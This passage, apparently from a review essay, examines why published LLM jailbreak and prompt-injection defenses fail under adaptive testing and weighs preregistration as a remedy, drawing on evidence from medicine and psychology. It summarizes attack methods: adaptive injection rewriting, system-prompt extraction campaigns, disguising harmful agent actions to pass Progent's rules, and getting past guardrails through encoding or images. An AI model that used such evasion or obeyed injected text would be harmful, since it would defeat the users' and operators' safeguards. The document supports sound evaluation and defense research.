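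They then proposed a replacement that follows refusal signals through several layers of the model, and attacked it themselves with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. That result is promising, but only the designers have tried to break the new defense, as was once true of JBShield when it reported 0%.

### Prompt injection tests in 2026

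Two tests published in April 2026 found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. The first, *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), tested eight prompt injection defenses on thirteen sets of tasks. Its adaptive attack used a small language model to rewrite the planted text based on how the defense had responded. Against PISanitizer, which tries to remove planted instructions from a document, a well-known fixed attack succeeded 4% of the time on average, while the adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time. Against PromptGuard, the rates were 25% and 92%.

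Two of the eight defenses held up better, but both made the system worse at ordinary tasks. Attention Tracker held the adaptive attack's success rate to 1%, but it rejected so much harmless material that the system's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 15%. With SecAlign++, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and the average score was 58%. The search by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which comes from the same line of research. The two tests used different models and tasks and don't contradict each other, but someone who had seen only the 21% figure would think much better of this kind of training.

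Geng and colleagues also planted text that stated a false answer to the user's question but gave no instructions. The model repeated the false answer 81% of the time without a defense, and between 44% and 82% of the time with every defense except Attention Tracker. A filter that looks for instructions can't detect such text because it contains none. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this is prompt injection or just an unreliable document, and a defense's published success rate depends on which definition they use.

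The second test showed how much the length of a test matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker, acting as the user, try to extract them. This is closer to a jailbreak than to instructions hidden in a web page. The attacker sent ten messages per round and used the replies to plan the next round. The attacker and the target model both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The team compared nine setups, including one with no defense and one with a combined defense that had one part removed.

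After 25 rounds, most of the defenses looked strong. Placing security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions had allowed one minor leak in 250 attacks, but in round 277 the same defense leaked nearly everything. The other four defenses that the team tested individually and broke failed in rounds 39, 49, 84 and 247. In each case the attacker got almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly succeeded. The early rounds gave little warning, so a 25-round test would have been just as misleading if it had been preregistered.

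### Checks outside the model

Two of the nine setups never leaked. Both used an output filter, which is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the model's instructions. The filter only compares text, so a prompt that may get the model to reveal a secret can't change how the filter works. Deep and colleagues count 15,000 attacks without a leak, but they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000.

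The result is weak because the filter and the scoring program both checked only for exact matches. If the model had given a secret in code or spelled it out letter by letter, the reply would have passed the filter and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, acknowledge this gap. They showed that a simple filter reliably stops a model from repeating a known string word for word. That is useful for protecting a password, but much less useful for blocking harmful advice, which a model can phrase in many ways.

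The other defenses also performed better in their tests than their conclusion suggests. They write that every defense relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke. But when they combined all the defenses except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst leak scored too low to have included any of the three secrets.

Some defenses for agents assume that an attacker may fool the model, and limit what it can do afterwards. Progent checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, and tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded (cited in Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation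 of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*).

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their re-test because planted text can't change an existing plan, so their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They added that such designs suit only some tasks. A user who asks an agent to read an email and act on it, for example, wants untrusted text to influence what the agent does. Limits on actions also don't prevent planted text from producing a false summary. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two indirect ways data could still leak.

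Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent with an injection written specifically to defeat it. Progent uses a language model to update its rules as the agent works, so they disguised the harmful action as a routine step, hoping this model would permit it. They used Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, in three AgentDojo settings and ran the experiment three times. Without a defense, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack against Progent succeeded even less often, at 2.6%.

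An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack, as the original white-box attack on thermometer encoding was. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey, and caution that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. In one of the three settings, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the evidence comes from the other two. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%. The team's company, LaunchSafe, builds its products on this approach.

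The argument for these designs is still stronger than the argument for most filters, because an attacker can beat a fixed rule about actions only by doing the damage with actions the rule allows or by finding a mistake in the rule. But no one has yet attacked these designs with nearly as wide a range of methods as Nasr and colleagues used.

### Two frontier models that held

The most encouraging evidence on jailbreaks comes from commercial models whose developers combine several protections. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI published a comparison of four flagship models, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

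The team looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 were. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

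Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one universal jailbreak by random search:

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × r

Here c is the average price of one attempt. The attacker first tries each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. A share s of the candidates passes, and the attacker tests these on 103 requests in total, enough to be reasonably sure that a jailbreak is universal. V is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both stages, so V / W is roughly how many candidates the attacker must try to find one that works. The last factor, r, raises the cost if the successful jailbreaks are mostly variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer distinct ways to break the defense.

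The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives no finite estimate. In that case, the team set W to 3, about the highest expected number consistent with seeing none at the 95% confidence level. This gave a minimum of $14,200 in each field for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

That minimum applies only to an attacker who draws from the same pool of attacks with the same tools. Someone with a better method might pay far less. The dollar amounts also depend heavily on the assumed procedure. Without the 8-request screen, the estimate for chemical weapons requests to Grok 4.5 rises from $102 to $719. The ranking of the models is more dependable because it stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

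All 1,500 attacks were static, meaning they did not adjust to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have cost too much, and they present the test as a minimum standard. They tested only chat, not agents. A model could also answer many individual harmful requests without any one jailbreak reaching the 75% threshold. So the two models passed a demanding static test, but many of the defenses broken in 2025 had also passed such tests on a smaller scale.

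FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but that it takes weeks. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a model whose parameters are public. Gleave had worked on these problems for a decade and was convinced for most of it that they were unsolvable. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping a model from giving detailed help with a harmful request over a long exchange. A jailbreak must keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to produce one wrong label.

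Gleave is less optimistic about requests that also have legitimate uses. A company can refuse a wide range of biology questions to be safe, and Claude Fable 5 routed his question about how sake ferments to a weaker model. A company can't refuse programming requests as broadly, because malicious code often looks much like ordinary system software and coding customers bring in most of the revenue.

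## Why defense claims fail and what would make them credible

Nearly every defense that researchers have broken had first passed its designers' own test. A passed test is good evidence only if a bad defense would probably have failed it. A claim about a defense is therefore credible to the extent that the passed test should raise a reader's belief that the defense holds.

### What a passed test is worth

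Suppose that one defense in ten is sound, meaning that it does what its designers claim. Let g be the share of sound defenses that pass a test, and b the share of unsound ones that pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a defense is sound once it has passed is

0.1g / (0.1g + 0.9b)

The table applies this formula to three imaginary tests of 1,000 defenses, 100 of them sound.

| Test | Sound defenses that pass | Unsound defenses that pass | Chance that a passing defense is sound |
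|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95 of 100 (95%) | 720 of 900 (80%) | 12% |
| Slightly stricter | 95 of 100 (95%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 13% |
| Demanding | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of published defenses are sound. In this example, passing the lenient test is weak evidence that a defense is sound, because most unsound defenses pass it too. The demanding test wrongly fails twice as many sound defenses, but passing it is much stronger evidence.

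Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model withstands it, that result is as informative as passing about 4,400 fixed prompts, assuming an unsafe model fails on one prompt in a thousand and a safe one on one in two thousand. An attack with a high success rate can still be a poor test. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a safe model is only 1.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand it.

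How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule requires odds of at least 100 to 1 that the model is safe. A defense that starts with a one-in-ten chance of being sound would have to pass the demanding test four times, since three passes bring the odds only to 81 to 1. Four passes are enough only if the tests are independent, and tests that all use the same kind of attack are not.

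Testers can estimate how often a bad defense would pass by running the same attack on a model known to have the weakness and recording how often it succeeds. Kaur recommends this check, called a positive control. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report the attack's success rate. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a control for image defenses. The researchers modify the classifier so that every test image has at least one adversarial version, then count how often the attack finds one. If the attack misses most of them, its failure against the real defense is little evidence that the defense works.

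Controls of this kind are harder to build for language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that testers can check their test of an image defense by removing the limit on pixel changes. If the defense still seems to hold, the test must be faulty. Attacks on text have no such limit to remove, and automated ones often fail even against models with no added defense.

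### Causes of failure

Defense claims seem to fail mostly because designers test against weak attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes a detector whose designers tested it with an attack that targeted the classifier but ignored the detector. They reported 99% accuracy under attack, but accuracy fell below 12% when the attack took the detector into account. The attacks that designers leave out are often well known. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later researchers often exposed flawed image defenses with standard methods that already existed when the defenses were published.

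Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe a similar problem with R2D2, a language model trained to resist the token-swapping program GCG. R2D2 also resists other attacks that, like GCG, try to force the model to begin its response with a set phrase. But it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Someone who tested R2D2 only with attacks similar to GCG would think it much safer than it is.

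Bugs in the test can make a good attack fail. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* includes an image defense with a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack. In a control test where adversarial images were guaranteed to exist, the original attack found them only 4% of the time. The test code had let some of the network's internal statistics change, so the model behaved differently during the attack. With a corrected test, accuracy fell to 1% or less. Bugs in language model tests can be even harder to notice. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling an invisible space character could reduce the success rate of the GCG attack by 28%.

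Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a more serious error in tests of guardrails, which are filters that screen a request before it reaches the model. When a guarded system refuses a request, either the guardrail has blocked it or the model has declined it, and papers usually report only the total. Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately for one text guardrail, using 100 prompts per condition:

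- When the attacker disguised the request by encoding it, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 prompts and was responsible for 41% to 45% of the refusals.
- When the attacker put the text in an image, which the guardrail could not read, it blocked nothing, and every refusal came from the model.
- When the test code showed the guardrail the original request without the disguise, it blocked 98 prompts and was responsible for 99% of the refusals.

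The test code gave the defense the undisguised request, which no real defender would see. This happened because the code stored each prompt in a single field, which could not hold both the attacker's text and the request behind it. A cleverer disguise would not have exposed the error, because the defense read the plain request whatever the attacker did. Zhang and colleagues found the same flaw in four other published test programs. After they corrected the error, the largest measured benefit of a different defense fell from 63 percentage points to 3.

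Some claims fail because the designers never said exactly what the defense was, or changed it afterwards. Sabre is the clearest case, since its designers released three new versions of the code after Carlini broke the first. Even small omissions matter. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several settings that a careful researcher might choose. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with the message format that Meta recommends and 85% with the default format in a popular software library. It succeeded 71% of the time when they stored the model's numbers less precisely, and 47% when they left out the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation. If a paper names only the model, readers can't tell which of these setups the researchers tested.

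The claim itself can be just as vague. Rando and colleagues note that a user can get harmful text from a model by supplying the text and asking the model to repeat it, and researchers haven't agreed whether this counts as an attack. Schwinn and colleagues object that some robustness benchmarks treat copying copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. These benchmarks' scores therefore reflect both how well a model resists attack and what its developer wanted it to do.

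Selective reporting is hard to document because the evidence is what the researchers left out. A clear case outside security is a paper on min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. The paper reported that people had compared min-p with one alternative. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), a reanalysis of the data, shows that those people had also scored a second alternative, and that the original paper omitted those scores, a third of the total, without explanation. The min-p researchers later added the missing scores to a table but did not revise their conclusions to match.

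Defense research offers similar opportunities. Beyer and colleagues found that researchers often test on only 40 to 159 prompts from a larger set, and in many cases explain the selection poorly or not at all. In those cases, readers cannot tell whether the researchers picked favorable prompts.

### Faulty scoring

Different scoring rules can give almost opposite results for the same attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time under a common rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the success rate was 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers just translated the request back into English.

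Researchers disagree about how well such judges work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several of them with more than 6,000 human labels and found that on average they did little better than chance. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two smaller sets of labeled answers, and the best, JADES, matched the human labels 92% of the time on one set and 95% on the other. The samples explain part of the difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the refusals that are easy to judge. One of Mu's two sets came from the designers of JADES, though JADES also did best on the other.

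Small error rates also build up over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a probability p of counting as a success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

In one of Mu's tests, JADES wrongly marked 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. If such errors were independent, a set of 50 harmless answers would contain at least one false success about 95% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many answers and keeps the most harmful-looking one went from the highest success rate to the lowest once the researchers corrected for judging errors.

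Errors of this kind make a defense look worse than it is, so they can't explain the near-zero attack success rates in defense papers. A judge that misses harmful answers makes a defense look better than it is. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defense uses the same judge as the test and blocks every answer the judge flags. That defense would get a perfect score even if it let through every harmful answer the judge missed.

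Papers are also hard to compare because they use different scoring rules and numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer are based on comparing success rates that measure different things.

### How large the effects are

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 10%, and a team tests its defense ten times, with 100 fresh prompts each time, and publishes only the lowest rate. The published rate would average about 6%, which is misleading but still far from zero. The team would need about 26,000 runs to have an even chance of getting at least one with no successes. By comparison, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks that raised success rates from near zero to above 90% for most of the twelve defenses they tested.

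Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured a similar kind of selection in ordinary machine learning. Across about 2,000 datasets, picking the best of ten random starting points improved the average score by a few hundredths at most, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain disappeared once a dataset had 5,000 rows. Roth studied tables of data, not attacks on models, but in both cases chance differences between runs shrink as the sample grows.

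Selection can distort results much more when researchers choose among tests that really differ. A team that could pick its scoring rule after seeing the results of the translation attack could report either 96.0% or 2.7%. A team could also make a broken defense look perfect by running a strong attack and hiding the result. Outside security, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions added about 100 points to the best score.

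So luck across repeated runs explains very little of the gap between published and re-tested results. Hidden tests with unfavorable results could explain more of it, but the known cases can be explained without them.

### Zero successes in 300 tries

Many defense papers report that an attack never succeeded. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it fails 300 times in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is about 5%, so 300 straight failures rule out a success rate much above 1% at 95% confidence. More generally, after n straight failures the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

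The limit holds only if the tries are independent, but prompts often come in families that share a template. As a rough correction, Kaur suggests dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If the 300 prompts come in families of ten and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 158 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises to about 1.9%.

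In an adaptive attack, a tester who sends 300 messages, basing each on the reply to the last, has run one campaign, not 300 independent trials. At 95% confidence, one failed campaign rules out only campaign success rates above 95%. To get a more precise estimate, testers have to run more campaigns, each with different people or random settings and nothing carried over from earlier ones.

The 1% limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300 in the test. Kaur shows that, without an assumption linking the test prompts to real ones, a test with no failures sets no limit on how often the defense fails in use, because the failures may all lie among inputs that the test rarely samples. A team that tries 300 old jailbreaks without success has learned almost nothing about whether a new one would work.

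Researchers seldom report the statistical uncertainty in their benchmark comparisons. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review that found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### The argument for preregistration

Preregistration is almost unknown in AI safety evaluation, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), whose researchers used it themselves and found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent result. Kaur recommends registering the kinds of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes fixing the model version, its settings and the exact prompts as well. Applied to defenses, the argument runs as follows:

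1. Many published claims about defenses are wrong.
2. A main reason is that researchers make choices after seeing how they affect the results.
3. A dated plan prevents such choices or lets readers notice them.
4. Without such choices, an unsound defense will usually fail the test.

If all four premises hold, a defense that passes a preregistered test is probably much better than one that passes an ordinary test. All five causes of failure support the premise that many claims are wrong. The table shows how each cause bears on the other three premises.

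| Cause | Choices after seeing results are a main reason | A dated plan prevents or reveals them | An unsound defense will then usually fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attacks | Mostly defeats | No effect | Defeats |
| Bugs in the test | Mostly defeats | No effect | Defeats |
| Undefined or changed defense | Supports, if the change came after the results | Supports, if the plan identifies the exact version | No effect |
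| Selective reporting | Supports | Supports | No effect |
| Faulty scoring | Supports, if researchers chose the rule after the results | Supports, if the plan fixes the rule | Defeats, if the rule misses real attacks |

The strongest objection to preregistration is that it neither strengthens a weak attack nor fixes faulty code. Zhang and colleagues registered predictions for their guardrail study, and the data contradicted the one about which part of a defense benefited from seeing the undisguised request. Registration made their error about the mechanism obvious, but they found a faulty prompt field by reading the code.

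These causes partly overlap with choices made after seeing results. Designers often revise a defense until their own attack stops working, and then stop strengthening the attack. They may also search hard for a bug when the defense does badly and not at all when it does well. A plan that fixed in advance how much effort goes into the attack and how the code is checked would limit both habits, but it would have to specify much more than the hypothesis and the statistical analysis.

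In the imaginary tests at the start, curbing selective reporting might turn the lenient test into the slightly stricter one, raising the chance that a passing defense is sound from 12% to 13%. Getting to 50% would require attacks that break most unsound defenses. Preregistration could help more if teams often hide strong attacks or switch scoring rules, but nobody has measured how often that happens in defense research.

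Beyer and colleagues also present a case for tolerating imperfect tests. Small tests take fewer resources and let researchers try more ideas, and other areas of machine learning, such as image generation, advanced quickly with flawed measures. This is a fair argument for early research, where a rough signal is enough to decide what to try next. It is weaker for a claim that a defense is ready to rely on, because people can see whether generated images have improved, but a defense that passes its tests may still fail against attacks that nobody tried.

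A dated plan at least shows how strong the attack will be before anyone knows the result. An expert who saw that a team planned to run only GCG with default settings could object while the team still had time to change the test, although preregistration does not require anyone to read the plan.

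## Preregistration and its record in other sciences

Researchers first adopted preregistration to address a weakness in statistical testing. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. That limit applies to a single test, and false positives build up over several tests, just as judging errors do over many jailbreak attempts. A researcher who measures five independent outcomes of a useless treatment has a 23% chance of at least one significant result, and with twenty outcomes the chance is 64%. If a paper reports only the significant outcome, the treatment looks effective and readers can't know about the others. Deciding late which participants to exclude, or when to stop collecting data, can have the same effect. Psychologists call this p-hacking, after the p-value that a statistical test produces. A related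 practice is HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), in which researchers present an idea they got from the data as if they had set out to test it.

Preregistration puts on record which outcome the researcher chose beforehand. The researcher can still look at twenty outcomes, but readers can discount the other nineteen.

### Origins and registry entries

Medicine adopted preregistration first. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry for tests of treatments for serious diseases. It opened in 2000 and now lists more than half a million studies. Soon after 2001, many leading medical journals began to require advance registration as a condition of publication.

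Psychologists took up the idea after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Michelle Vaccaro of MIT recounts the best-known case in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. A large collaboration repeated published psychology experiments and reported in 2015 that 97% of the originals had found a significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. A registry for parapsychology studies had opened in 2012, as Wiseman and Watt (2026) describe in *Study preregistration*. The American Economic Association opened one for randomized trials in 2013, and *Psychological Science* published its first article with a "Preregistered" badge in February 2015.

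To preregister a study, a psychologist usually fills in a form on a site such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework. The form asks for the hypotheses, the planned sample size, the rules for excluding data, the outcome measures and the statistical analysis. The site timestamps the form, and the researcher decides when to make it public. Researchers who change the plan later can file a new version. If they don't, readers can still find the change by comparing the plan with the paper, as *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* explains. An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov also separates the primary outcome, which is the main measure for judging the treatment, from the secondary outcomes.

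### Heart trials before and after registration

The most striking evidence for registration comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

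The later trials' other results suggest why registration might have mattered. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, 12 to 14 trials could have reported a success, depending on whether those twelve include the two that found a benefit on their primary outcome. That is 48% to 56%, close to the success rate before 2000.

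Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. About the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in the later period (64%) as in the earlier one (60%), so the later treatments did not face tougher comparisons. Drug companies had supported nearly all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the Institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore did not claim that registration caused the drop.

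Another weakness of the comparison is that 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, according to the paper's table. The registry had not yet opened, so these trials must have registered partway through. Registering then could still have prevented researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is not the same as committing to a plan before any data exist.

### Psychology and economics

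Later comparisons have been less favorable to preregistration. In psychology, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (*Preregistration in practice*, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. They expected fewer positive results from the preregistered studies, but the shares were nearly identical, at 69% with preregistration and 68% without. The average effect was somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (a correlation of 0.29, against 0.36), but that difference could easily have been chance.

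The preregistered studies were better planned. In 55% of them, the researchers had calculated how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others. The median sample was also larger, at 216 people compared with 116. Preregistration may not have caused these differences, because careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

The way the team counted may also partly explain the equal shares of positive results. They counted tests of the registered hypotheses in preregistered studies, but nearly every result in the results section of the others, including minor ones that were less likely to be positive. Two earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results with preregistration (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both had included registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. In a more recent review, *Brain Association Studies in 2024*,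 81% of preregistered studies reported at least one significant link between the brain and a psychological trait or behavior, compared with 97% of the rest. Only 26 of the 515 studies were preregistered, so the 81% figure is imprecise.

Economics offers a more useful comparison, because the American Economic Association's registry requires only basic details and makes a full analysis plan optional. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in leading economics journals. It counts 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 of them with a full plan.

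Researchers looked for suspiciously many results just past the threshold for significance. In a narrow band around the threshold, about as many results should just reach significance as just miss it. A surplus of results that just reach it suggests that scientists kept adjusting their analyses until the results were significant, or that journals rejected results that fell short.

Registration alone made no detectable difference to this pattern. Brodeur and his co-authors also estimated that journals were 1.65 times as likely to publish significant results as insignificant ones from registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely from unregistered trials. A full plan did seem to help. Among registered trials, the share of borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower with a full plan than without one. The publication advantage for significant results was also smaller,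 at 1.38 times with a plan and 2.09 times without.

That finding is tentative. The team had not planned this part of the analysis, and the difference in borderline results appeared at the usual 5% threshold but not at 10%. Trials with a full plan also did no better on this test than trials with no registration, perhaps because researchers who choose to register differ from those who don't.

Many of the registrations would not have constrained the researchers. Some listed outcomes such as "female empowerment" or "business practices" that could cover dozens of measures. About a third of the results in preregistered articles were for outcomes the registration had not described. The team also counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers registered it at any time before it ended. Only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began.

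### Keeping to the plan

A plan protects readers only if researchers follow it or say where they departed from it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (*Comparing dream to reality*, 2021) checked the first articles to earn the "Preregistered" badge in *Psychological Science*. Of 38 plans, they set aside 4 because they could not tell which document was final, and 7 because the plans lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

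Only 2 of the remaining 27 studies fully followed their plans, and one more disclosed all of its changes. The other 24 made at least one change that they did not fully disclose. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12). Many deviations are harmless. For example, one team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and explained this in the paper. But a reader who sees the badge and never opens the plan cannot tell whether a change was harmless or produced the result.

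Medical journals did little better, despite stronger rules. In late 2015, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and explain any changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke these rules. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

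The team wrote to the five journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. Checking each trial took one to seven hours. Registration made it possible to find the discrepancies, but the journals' reviewers and editors had let them through, and most readers would never have heard about them.

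### A favorable study retracted

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, one of the most prominent studies in favor of preregistration. According to UC Santa Barbara's announcement, four laboratories spent six years discovering 16 new findings and trying to repeat them, using preregistration, large samples and close copies of the original procedures. The researchers reported that 86% of the repeats succeeded. A co-author headed the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration.

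*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), states that the authors said they had preregistered the measures and analyses behind their main claim, but had not. It also states that they chose some of these after seeing the data, misdescribed what the project was originally designed to test, and reported the data and analyses incompletely.

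In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. The paper stated that the laboratories had also preregistered their pilot studies, but she found only a handful of those registrations. The investigation took more than seven months, although earlier reviewers had already objected that the paper included too little about the pilots.

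The retraction removes a result that people had cited as evidence that preregistration works, but it isn't evidence that preregistration fails. Even an accurate version of the result could not have isolated the effect of preregistration, because the laboratories used several good practices at once. The project's public files helped critics compare the claims with the record, but a reader who trusted the word "preregistered" would still have been misled for almost a year.

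### Does commitment make a test more severe?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if there were one. Few unsound defenses would therefore pass a severe test. Supporters and critics of preregistration disagree about whether committing to a plan makes a test more severe or only lets other people see how severe it was.

The twenty outcomes above support the first view. A researcher who can report any of them will find evidence for a useless treatment 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a researcher held to one outcome, even if both collect the same data.

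Suppose two researchers each plan a single analysis and carry it out exactly, but only one files the plan. Their tests are equally severe, and filing the plan only gives other people a reason to believe that its test was severe. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, who defends preregistration, took roughly this position in 2019. In his view, registering a study does not in itself make it better, and the purpose is to let others judge how severely it tested the prediction.

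Aba Szollosi and colleagues were more critical in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They thought that psychology's larger problem was weak theory, which preregistration does not address. If a theory is so loosely tied to its predictions that a failed prediction would not count against it, preregistering the prediction doesn't make the test any harder. They also questioned supporters' sharp distinction between exploring data and confirming a hypothesis, since good research often moves back and forth between the two.

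These positions can be reconciled. Preregistration makes a test more severe if the researcher would otherwise have searched for a good result. If not, it only lets readers see how severe the test was, which is still useful because they can't otherwise tell the two kinds of researcher apart. It doesn't improve a test that was weak to begin with, so the criticism about weak theories also applies to AI defenses, where the weakness is in the attacks used to test them.

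Preregistration might also help indirectly. One reply to Hullman's post argued that it reduces the motive to run bad studies by making it harder to get impressive results from them. This is plausible in psychology, where a sloppy study with one fixed analysis will often find nothing. It is less plausible for defenses, because a sloppy attack will often find nothing too, which makes the designers' defense look impressive.

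### Early proposals for machine learning

Machine learning researchers already set some data aside to test a finished model, which guards against one kind of self-deception. Bell and Kampman (2021) pointed out in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that researchers can still try several ideas on a benchmark and publish only the best, which resembles HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), or keep adjusting a model's settings until it beats the alternatives. Bell and Kampman suggested that teams declare in advance which settings they would search, but recognized that good settings are hard to predict and that a plan might have to name the search method instead.

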